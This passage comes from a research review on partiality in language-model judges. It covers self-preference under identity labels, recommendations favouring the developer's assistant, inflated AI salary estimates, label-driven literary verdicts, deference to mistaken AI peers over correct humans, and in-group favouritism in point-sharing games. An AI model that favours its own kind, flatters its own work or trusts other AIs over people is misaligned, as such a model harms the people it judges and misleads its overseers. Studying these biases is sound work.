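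Leaving the name out of the prompt would probably not make newer models neutral. The researchers asked four models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which model they were. Without a system prompt, the models correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials.

### Whether the models are playing a part

Merely mentioning a name in the prompt could make a model favour it, an effect psychologists call priming. To test this, Lehr and colleagues told the models who they were not. Under two of three wordings, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and 0.44 for its own name over Gemini's when told that it was not ChatGPT, and 0.77 and 0.82 when told that it was not Gemini, the opposite of what priming would produce. Under the third wording the order reversed, with scores of 0.50 and 0.38, and Gemini's results were also mixed. The researchers accept that priming may play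 some part, but no denial changed the scores nearly as much as the swing from 0.94 to 0.002.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A model told that it is Gemini may favour Gemini because it is playing the part. The researchers reasoned that a model playing a role should drop the preference if the role includes being impartial, so they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's score for its own name over Gemini's fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while Gemini's score for its own name stayed at 0.99. GPT-4o also refused the task in 65 of 480 trials. The researchers regard these results as strong evidence against role-play.

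It is weaker than they suggest. An instruction can fail to remove a bias whatever caused it, and ChatGPT is still ChatGPT when instructed to be neutral. The task also left little room for neutrality, because the prompt told the model to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly. The model could have divided the words evenly, but nothing in the prompt suggested that this was acceptable.

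Another experiment used no system prompt and replaced the names with pronouns. GPT-4o sorted 98% of the words in favour of "us", "we" and "ourselves" over "them", "others" and "themselves", and Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted 81% that way. The researchers argue that the models could not have been playing a role because nobody had assigned one. However, people write more warmly about "us" than about "them", and the researchers suggest that the preference may come from language learned in pre-training. A model that learned this pattern could pair "we" with "peace" without taking the pronoun to refer to itself.

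The experiments therefore make priming an unlikely main cause but do not rule out role-play. Role-play and adopting an identity may not differ in a language model, since in both cases a sentence describes a character and the model answers as that character would. One difference would be a preference that lasted after the character changed, but GPT-4o's preference for the name GPT did not last.

### Job candidates, software and a medical chatbot

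Word associations do not always carry over to decisions. In earlier work cited by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when selecting people for them. Lehr and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash three tasks that looked like real requests for advice. In one, an executive wanted to hire a marketing manager, and the candidate's profile included praise for one AI model and a dismissive remark about another. The other tasks concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one of the models. For each task, the models answered four questions on a seven-point scale.

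For the comparisons between GPT and Gemini, the table shows how many points higher the judge rated the option linked to the name it had been given.

| Judge | Option | Advantage when given its true name | Advantage when given the rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Job candidate | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | Security software | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Medical chatbot | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Job candidate | 0.06 | 0.18 |
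| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Security software | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Medical chatbot | −0.06 | 0.33 |

Across all 12 comparisons, including those with Claude, the advantage averaged about 0.08 points when the judge was given its true name and a little over 0.2 when it was given a false one. The smaller figure is the relevant one for ordinary use, where a system prompt normally gives a model its real name.

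The study's standardised effects sound much larger than the raw differences. GPT-4o's 0.28-point advantage for the security software is reported as an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. A standardised effect is the difference divided by the spread of the ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points. The effect is therefore very consistent, but it amounts to about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

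A small, consistent advantage can decide between similar options. If one rating is drawn at random for each option, the option associated with the judge's assigned name wins about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral hardly changed this rate, which fell from 66.1% to 64.9% in the comparisons with Claude. How often the bias would change a real decision depends on how much differences in quality move the same ratings. A strong candidate who had insulted ChatGPT might still score well above a weak one who had praised it.

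The hiring result could also be explained without self-preference. When advising an employer, a model that identifies as ChatGPT could infer that the firm uses ChatGPT and reasonably mark down a candidate who dislikes the tool. This would not explain the medical chatbot's safety ratings, which include the study's largest advantage.

### The same work under two labels

Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever of three commercial models was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, though both may have been responding to the reputations attached to the names.

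To avoid this problem, Chae and colleagues used labels that didn't name a model. They reused the selections of story ingredients that ten recent models had judged without labels. For each judge, they took 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally, with one selection by the judge and one by another model in each pair. The judge then scored every selection separately under both "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

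The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. Actual authorship changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, so the label effect is not limited to the older models that Lehr and colleagues tested. Scores also followed the stated author when the labels on GPT-4's news summaries were swapped.

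The judges produced this gap in different ways. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of their "own" work, by 0.28 and 0.44 points respectively. GPT-5.5 left the scores of its "own" work unchanged but lowered those of work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but the other model's by more.

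The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Simple favouritism should not lower any score. The judges may have treated proposals labelled as their own as bolder and therefore harder to carry out, but the experiment did not test this.

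Judges in ordinary use seldom receive such explicit labels. One exception is self-refinement, in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. There the label correctly identifies the draft as the model's own, but it could still lead the model to judge the draft too leniently.

### The maker and its products

Identity labels also changed models' preferences between AI companies. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it scored 0.98 for OpenAI over Google on the word-pairing task, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it scored 0.10. The labels had a weaker effect on preferences between the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under either name, with scores for Altman of 0.38 as ChatGPT and 0.09 as Gemini. The researchers suspect that the models already favoured Pichai too strongly for the label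 to reverse the preference.

Recommendations are a more practical test, because a company could profit if its model steered customers towards its products. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name, choose or recommend a brand in 42 categories, from running shoes to search engines. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. Parikh reports that models generally favour their own developer's assistant.

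The models do not favour their developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. This is evidence against a general bias towards the developer's business, at least for these products, and suggests that models mainly favour their developer's assistant. Even that preference could have other causes. A model's training may include more material about its own assistant than about rivals, and Claude may recommend itself because the person asking is already using it.

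Parikh works at Cornell Tech, so the study is independent of the developers, though Parikh discloses that Claude helped run the tests and draft the paper. The questions were short and gave no personal details, so the models may answer differently when a user explains what the assistant is for.

### AI as the answer to open questions

Models also favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi and colleagues published a study of 17 models in January 2026 and later a revised version with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked the models 100 open questions about what to study, where to work, which sectors to invest in and what kind of company to start. A typical question was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" The prompts did not mention AI or offer any options.

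In the first version, four commercial models listed AI in 99% of their answers about fields to study, 100% about start-up sectors, 84% about industries to work in and 70% about investment sectors. When AI appeared, its average rank was 1.2. Thirteen models with public parameters listed it somewhat less often, in 75% of cases, with an average rank of 1.8. The newer models also listed it about three-quarters of the time, nearly always in first place.

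These lists show how prominent AI is in the models' advice, but not that the advice is wrong. There is no agreed answer to which field is best to study, and AI may be a sensible suggestion. The questions also asked for the current "best", "leading" or "most promising" options, and the researchers cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

Salaries provide a firmer standard because the researchers could compare the models' estimates with wages in US Labor Department records of employers' applications to hire foreign workers. In the paper's revised version, the models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than pay for closely matched jobs outside AI. In the first version, the difference was 10.3 points for commercial models and 4.2 points for the others.

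The experiment that changed only the job title makes the cause clearer. With an AI title, the models' estimates were about 7.3% too high, even after allowing for the higher pay in AI jobs. The researchers swapped whole titles, not only the word "AI", so other words in the titles may account for some of the difference.

The revised study also tested models' estimates of how many degrees and other credentials academic programmes awarded. Relative to the official counts, the estimates for AI programmes were 28% higher than those for neighbouring computing programmes, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. The difference from computer science programmes alone was 39%. All 11 models erred in the same direction.

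Part of this error may arise because many AI programmes are new. A new programme usually awards few degrees in its first years, so an estimate based on a typical programme's size will be too high. The researchers adjusted for earlier awards, but when they included only programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference fell to about 15% and was only just statistically significant. The salary results are stronger evidence of a bias towards AI because the title experiment held the rest of the job constant.

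### Favour for one's kind, or an echo of enthusiasm

Trabelsi and colleagues do not claim to know whether a model that overestimates AI salaries is favouring its own kind or repeating patterns in its training data. They point out that public discussion links AI with growth and innovation, and that models may learn this link in pre-training. They also suggest that system prompts describing the model as an AI assistant, and training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, could strengthen the link. Later models may then learn the same link from text written by earlier ones.

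An experiment in the first version of the study fits the idea that models echo their training text better than the idea that they favour AI. The researchers measured how closely 12 models' internal representations of 14 academic fields matched those of general phrases. "Artificial Intelligence" was, on average, the closest match for phrases such as "The leading academic discipline", but also for "The most disappointing academic discipline". A model that favoured AI should connect it more with praise than with criticism, while one merely trained on a lot of text about AI might connect it with any statement about academic fields. However, these similarity measures are only a rough guide to meaning, and the revised version replaces this experiment with the one on degrees.

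A model can also develop a preference without training on text that praises the thing it prefers. Parikh studied three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, increased the models' preference for the brands that most models end up recommending by 11 to 24 points. Yet the training data contained almost no examples of those brands. In a search of 260,000 pairs used for one model, the answer marked as better recommended one of the brands in only three pairs.

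GPT-4o had rated the training answers for another of these models, Tulu 3 8B. On questions where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu originally favoured, the training moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14 points, and Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If the result holds, a pro-AI bias could spread in a similar way from a model that rates training answers to the model trained on them, whether or not either model treats AI as its own kind.

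Researchers could test these explanations by adapting the identity-label experiments and repeating the salary test with a prompt that describes the judge as a human economist. If models favour AI because they identify as AI, the extra pay they predict for AI jobs should shrink. If they are repeating enthusiasm from their training, the premium should stay about the same, and other fashionable fields should receive a similar one.

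## Judging people and AIs when each is labelled

If language models favoured AI because they identified with it, labelling one of two parties as the AI should help that party. The label does help in some experiments, but in others it counts against the AI, and it can sway models more than it sways people. Whether it helps or hurts depends on what is labelled and what the model has to decide.

### The same passage under two labels

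Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 of these exercises to test how labels affect literary judgment. Each human version, taken from Barbara Wright's English translation, was paired with one by GPT-4, which was given a plain account of the story and a short instruction, such as to retell it as science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions better matched the style.

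Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, which put GPT-4's passage under Queneau's name. The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's passage.

| Label on GPT-4's passage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| AI-generated (true) | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Human-written (false) | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When models were the judges, GPT-4's passages lost 19.6 points if labelled correctly and gained 14.7 if labelled falsely, a difference of 34.3 points for identical text. When people were the judges, the difference was 13.7 points. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than the human judges were on average. The labels had the weakest effect on Llama 4 Maverick and the strongest on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

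A judge could reasonably prefer a passage labelled as Queneau's, since he invented the exercises. So Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In another version, they described the AI as award-winning and the other author only as a human. Both versions produced swings of similar size, so Queneau's fame does not explain the result.

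The penalty was not limited to GPT-4's writing either. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 exercises, and the same 14 models judged them against Queneau's. They chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The slight preference for unlabelled AI text was much weaker than the one for unlabelled product descriptions, and correct labels reversed it. Requiring labels on AI-written text could therefore reverse an AI judge's bias instead of removing it.

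The labels also changed the reasons the models gave. Wright's Cockney version uses phonetic spelling throughout, while GPT-4's mostly adds slang to standard English. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials, and some praised Wright's care with the accent. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and some called Wright's caricatured or nearly incomprehensible.

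Labels affected judgments even in an exercise with a rule that anyone can check, a ban on the letter "e". Wright's version obeys the ban, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it more often under the AI label (12 of 31) than under the human label (6 of 33), though these numbers are small.

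In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the verdict in about a third of cases, and the models nearly always gave reasons supporting the new verdict. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so Haverals and Martin do not treat them as a record of how the models chose. Either way, the reasons are little help to a losing contestant, because the same judge might have argued just as fluently for the opposite verdict.

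This penalty is compatible with the finding that recent judges give higher scores to work labelled as their own. That experiment compared the judge's own work with work labelled "another language model", while this one compared AI authors with human authors. A judge could prefer human authors to AI authors and still prefer itself to other models. Haverals and Martin ran their first experiment between April and June 2025, so it does not show how 2026 models respond to the same labels.

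### What models say about experts and how they bet

People often distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform human experts, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two well-known experiments on algorithm aversion for language models. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet.

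In the first experiment, each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All eight models rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. When the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent", the models gave it even lower ratings, whereas a bias toward other language models would have raised them.

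In the second experiment, the researchers showed a model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on the expert and the algorithm equally often.

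Although the models expressed more trust in people, they bet on the algorithm more often than on the human expert in all six tasks. They did so about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When the researchers replaced the expert with a second algorithm in two of the tasks, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human label seems to have caused the difference.

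In January 2026 the researchers repeated both experiments with six newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller relative of each). This time, the average trust ratings for experts and algorithms were close to equal, but all six models rated the algorithm higher in more than half of their comparisons. The margin must therefore usually have been smaller when the algorithm was rated higher than when the expert was.

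The newer models were also much better at betting on whoever had the better record. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients and apply to a typical task.

| Models | Correct bets when the expert was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

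The difference that remains in the newer models just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Much of the older models' apparent bias against people may have come from a general weakness at reading a track record. A model that cannot tell which predictor did better has to rely on its assumptions, and algorithms have a good reputation for forecasting. Bo and colleagues do not know why the stated ratings changed, but they suggest better reasoning or training text that reflects the public's growing approval of AI.

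### Wrong answers from AIs and from people

AI labels helped when models had to decide whose answer to believe. Soffer and colleagues adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people said which of three lines matched another in length. Only one person in each group was a real participant. When the others, who worked for Asch, all gave the same wrong answer, the participant went along with them about 32% of the time.

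The researchers tested 12 models with publicly available parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, on nine sets of questions, including school science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again, after scripted answers from seven invented participants who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that option.

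With no labels on the participants, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. In another version, the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant and labelled each participant as an AI assistant or a human. The models then adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from AIs and 11.8% of the time when it came from people. The rise for AIs was statistically significant but the fall for people was not, so the models deferred more to other AIs without clearly deferring less to people.

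Soffer and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the human label made so little difference. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which could stop them from discounting it. Or the models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, in which case the unlabelled rate of 13.3% is also the rate for human peers. Either way, the AI label led the models to abandon about four more correct answers in every hundred.

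The models were no less likely to side with the mistaken AIs when a human gave the correct answer. They did so 20.0% of the time when the seven participants were six mistaken AIs and one correct human, compared with 17.4% when all seven were mistaken AIs. Soffer and colleagues warn that the same could happen in code review, if several AI reviewers approve a change, one human objects and another AI decides whose comments to act on.

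A model might trust an AI assistant over an unknown person because it expects the assistant to be better at exam questions, not out of loyalty to other AIs. Labels that imply competence had a large effect. When the prompt called the participants safety-aligned or safety-audited, without mentioning the model's own status, the models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when it said the participants lacked this credential. To separate the effect of perceived reliability from that of group membership, researchers need groups whose names carry no information about their members.

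### Groups that mean nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published experiments with such groups in 1971. They assigned schoolboys to two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on something trivial, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

The boys could not give money to themselves, and they had no history with the recipients. Most still gave more to members of their own group. Many chose a division that put their group further ahead of the other, even though a different division would have earned their group more money. Psychologists call groups like these minimal groups and the behaviour in-group favouritism, which means treating members of one's own group better only because they belong to it.

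Soffer and colleagues created minimal groups by telling each language model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. The models adopted wrong answers from Blue participants 16.4% of the time and from Green participants 4.2% of the time. Swapping the colours gave almost the same result. The table compares these rates with those for the other labels, first when the models gave only an answer and then when they explained their reasoning before answering.

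| Who gave the wrong answer | Adopted, answer only | Adopted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled participants | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| People | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |

The gap between the two colours is 12.2 points, more than twice the 5.6-point gap between AIs and people. Because a meaningless label produces a larger gap, a special bond among AIs is a poor explanation for the AI–human gap. The colour labels worked mainly by making the models distrust the other group. Human labels did not have this effect, so the models do not seem to treat people as outsiders the way they treat Green participants.

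People react to groups in the same direction but far more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people adopted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when it came from their own group, and 8% when it came from a rival group.

Reasoning removed most of the differences. All the rates then lay between 4.7% and 8.1%, and only the colour groups still had a statistically significant effect. The human dissenter also no longer made the results worse. But operators often limit reasoning to save money on computing time, which would bring the group effects back. The 12 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment does not show how large the effects are in the newest models.

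### What favouritism costs

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested how models share points rather than whether they adopt a wrong answer, which is closer to Tajfel's task. Eight copies of a model were split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each copy repeatedly divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Chen scored favouritism as the points for the model's own group minus the points for the other, so a nine–one split scores 8. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and, in a smaller set of tests, three Claude models.

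In one version, the models could not keep any points for themselves, so they lost nothing by being generous. Chen summarises the effect of a group label alone in this version as 6 to 9 points, but that range describes the more biased models. The effect ranged from 0 to 9.6 points across individual models, and only seven of the 15 OpenAI models scored above 6. In the other version, the models could keep points for themselves, and the effect dropped to about 2 points.

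Part of that drop occurs because a model that keeps points has fewer to hand out. In one test, the models kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they gave their own group that many more of the remaining six points, the split would be about 4.3 to 1.7, or 72% for their own group. When giving doesn't reduce the model's own points, an effect of 6 points means a split of eight to two, or 80%. Making models give from their own points clearly reduces how much the other group loses, but it may change the proportions less than the drop in points suggests.

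Other evidence shows more clearly that the test exaggerates bias when the model cannot keep any points. When Chen deleted a sentence telling the model that it would receive nothing either way, the share of ten–nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. When the model could keep points, these splits disappeared. Tajfel's original human result also came from boys who could not keep anything for themselves.

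The behaviour the models had seen from others affected their favouritism more than the label did. Chen let the groups play ten rounds, then tested each model again in the version where giving was costly. This history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 the increase was about 3.5 to 8 points. In another experiment, Chen wrote the histories in advance. Some showed each group favouring itself, and others showed the model's own group favouring the other group. The last two columns of the table give the resulting favouritism in the costly version.

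| Model | Label only, giving free | Label only, giving costly | Saw each group favour itself | Saw own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
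| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

After a history of equal splits, no model's favouritism exceeded 1.6 points. After a history in which their own group favoured the other group, all 18 models also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that the models conform to their group's past behaviour and have no fixed attachment to the group.

Among the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked impartial when copies of the same model played together, because they started with equal splits and then saw only equal splits. But after a history of favouritism, they favoured their own side by more than 5 points. A test without such a history would not have detected this bias. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

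The results could also reflect reciprocity rather than conformity, because the histories showed how particular individuals had behaved. Where each group favoured itself, a model's own teammate had been generous to it. Chen tested this explanation with histories in which the teammate had been stingy and the outsider generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models then favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their teammate. When Chen hid the group labels and gave the recipients new names, favouritism almost disappeared in 14 of the 15 models.

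Repayment probably explains a good part of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because after ordinary rounds of play, 13 models also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label and had never given them anything.

When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini and some other small and mid-sized models, but it persisted under every wording in the nine stronger models. The study never paired a group of AIs with a group of people, so it does not show that a model would learn to favour AIs by watching them favour one another.

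Chen's comparison of free and costly choices is also relevant to the claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that models value AI welfare above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of hypothetical outcomes and fitted a scale of values to the answers. On that scale, GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing, and that of some other AIs, above that of certain people.

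Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell later found, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), that small changes in how researchers present questions can considerably change survey-style measurements of models' preferences. Hypothetical choices also have no consequences for the model, and Chen found the largest label effects under that condition. The models in Bo and colleagues' study also stated one preference and bet according to another. The scale describes how GPT-4o answered a certain kind of question, but is weak evidence about how a model would treat people in an actual decision.

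### Whether models are imitating people

Soffer and colleagues think the group effects most likely come from the models' training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting strangers. Unlike humans, models did not evolve in small groups whose members had to trust one another to survive. They cite Hu and colleagues, who found that base models express solidarity with "us" and hostility towards "them" before any training as assistants. Later training made the models express less hostility.

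Imitation could also explain why an AI label sometimes lowers a model's rating. People often criticise AI writing, and Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn to associate an AI label on a literary passage with criticism. Even without a general attitude to AI, a model that had absorbed human habits could dismiss AI poetry, rate algorithms more highly as the public warms to them, and side with whichever group a prompt assigns to it.

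However, an explanation that fits results in both directions is hard to test. None of these studies measured how the models' training text describes AI authors or AI peers, so nobody could have used that text to predict the results. Simple copying also doesn't easily explain the effect sizes, since literary labels influenced models 2.5 times as much as they influenced people, while group labels influenced them much less.

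Haverals and Martin attribute the stronger effect to training on human preferences, which rewards models for deferring to people. Soffer and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to habits that models picked up without the motives behind them. Either explanation may be right, but neither has been tested separately.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found more direct evidence that models copy behaviour described in a prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models also came to favour Tenits.

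They did so even when the prompt said only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference doesn't imply that people like Tenits more, because anyone would choose 12 items over 11 of equal value. The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, when the prompt explicitly described it as a bias. The more loss aversion a scientific report described, the more the models showed after reading it.

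These experiments concerned money rather than groups, and the models copied behaviour from the prompt rather than from their training text. But the results resemble Chen's, and the effect had a similar limit. The models' preference for the popular currency weakened when choosing it would have cost them more, just as group labels had less effect when the models could keep points for themselves.

Together the two studies suggest a narrower form of the imitation hypothesis. Chen's models reversed their favouritism when their own group favoured the other side, whereas a model that only repeated the attitudes towards groups in its training text should favour its own group whatever it had just seen. Models may therefore learn from training text to follow the people or agents around them, more than to favour any particular group. If so, a model could treat AIs and people equally in one setting and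 unequally in another because it had seen different examples.

Post-training could also contribute. Soffer and colleagues note that developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should obey but say little about how much weight it should give another AI's answer. Developers who train agents to work together reward them for collaborating, which could unintentionally strengthen their trust in other AIs. Outside researchers cannot check this unless companies disclose how they train models to treat one another.

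## Whether partiality without gain is a form of self-interest

The judges in most of these experiments had nothing to gain, and many still favoured certain texts, names or groups. Someone who trusts machine officials because they have no relatives to favour could accept this and still say that a language model has no interests. On this view, having an interest requires a stake in the outcome, and a bias is only a defect, like a scale that reads too high. A critic could reply that an official who regularly favours his own side has an interest in every sense that matters to the other side. The disagreement is partly about what the models do and partly about what "interest" means.

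### Four causes of a skewed verdict

Self-interest means seeking one's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* describes psychological egoism as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. In this sense, an act is self-interested if that aim explains it, so something without welfare cannot act from self-interest.

Partiality means giving weight to a party's connection with oneself where only the merits should count. A partial person can still be unselfish. The philosopher C. D. Broad used the name "self-referential altruism" for the common-sense view that people owe more to their relatives, friends and compatriots than to strangers. Helping one's own child is altruistic because the aim is the child's good, and self-referential because the helper would do less for a stranger's child. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia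 of Philosophy, counts Broad among the philosophers behind the standard account of egoism and altruism, which treats both as descriptions of what motivates people.

A judge's verdict may also favour work like the judge's own because of taste or plain error. Suppose four people each judge a prize for history essays:

- Anna owns shares in the firm that will publish the winner, so she picks the essay that should sell best.
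- Ben picks an essay because a former pupil of his wrote it. He gets nothing out of it.
- Clara likes short sentences and few footnotes, which is also how she writes. She picks an essay that has both, by someone she has never met.
- David gives the wrong date for a treaty in his own book, and marks down every essay that gives the right one.

All four might choose the same essay, and the losing entrants could not tell from the result why they lost. They could find out by changing one thing at a time. Anna would lose her reason for favoring the essay if she sold the shares. Ben would choose differently if he learned that a stranger wrote it, Clara if an editor lengthened its sentences, and David if someone showed him the treaty. Researchers study LLM judges in the same way, by changing labels, wording or rewards and checking whether the verdict changes.

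The causes can also occur together. If Clara taught her pupils to write as she does, her taste will favour their essays even when she doesn't know who wrote them. Ben may come to sincerely believe his pupil's essay is the best.

### The argument that models have an interest

The critic's case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For the purpose of deciding whether to trust an official, an interest is any steady disposition to favour parties because of their link to the official and not on their merits.
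2. Language models that act as judges have such a disposition.
3. Language models that act as judges therefore have an interest, though no money is involved.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. It leaves open whether models are selfish. By the first premise, Ben has an interest in the prize, just as Anna does. Clara and David have none, because they would treat a stranger's essay the same way. The critic therefore needs evidence that models resemble Ben, and showing that a model's own text gets more votes than it deserves isn't enough.

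### Whether an interest needs a payoff

The first premise uses "interest" in a broad sense, which has existed alongside narrower ones for centuries. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, trace the word to a Latin phrase meaning "to be between" or "to make a difference". In fifteenth-century Europe it was a euphemism for usury, and to have an interest was to have a claim to property. By the sixteenth century people also used it for whatever drives human behaviour, including that of rulers.

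Much of the modern debate about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where the most widely used definition derives from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1993 work. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. Wiersma and colleagues report that Thompson's secondary interests also include relationships and the desire for prestige or power. He did not think these interests were wrong in themselves, but they become a problem when they compromise the primary interest or appear to.

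For an AI delegate that awards contracts, the primary interest would be the public's interest in getting the best bid. A disposition to favour bids written by the same model would interfere with that interest much as a friendship might. But Thompson's examples all concern what people want or whom they are attached to. Komesaroff and colleagues, quoted in *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden*, instead define an interest as a commitment, goal, duty or obligation that belongs to a social role. An instruction to promote the developer's products might give a model an interest in that sense, but a habit left over from training would not.

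Official rules differ too. According to *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's General Medical Council address only financial conflicts. NHS England's rules include non-financial interests, but only those that bring a personal benefit, such as professional reputation, so Ben would have nothing to declare under them. *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme* describes a broader code at NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines. Under that code, publicly expressing a clear opinion on the matter under review counts as an interest even without payment, as does holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter.

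*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) makes the best-known case against the broad view. It begins with a Scottish judge who in 2005 ruled against a lifelong smoker in a suit against Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had dedicated their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy think he had this backwards, because industry funding shifts research results towards the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound, and worrying about everyone's beliefs distracts from that.

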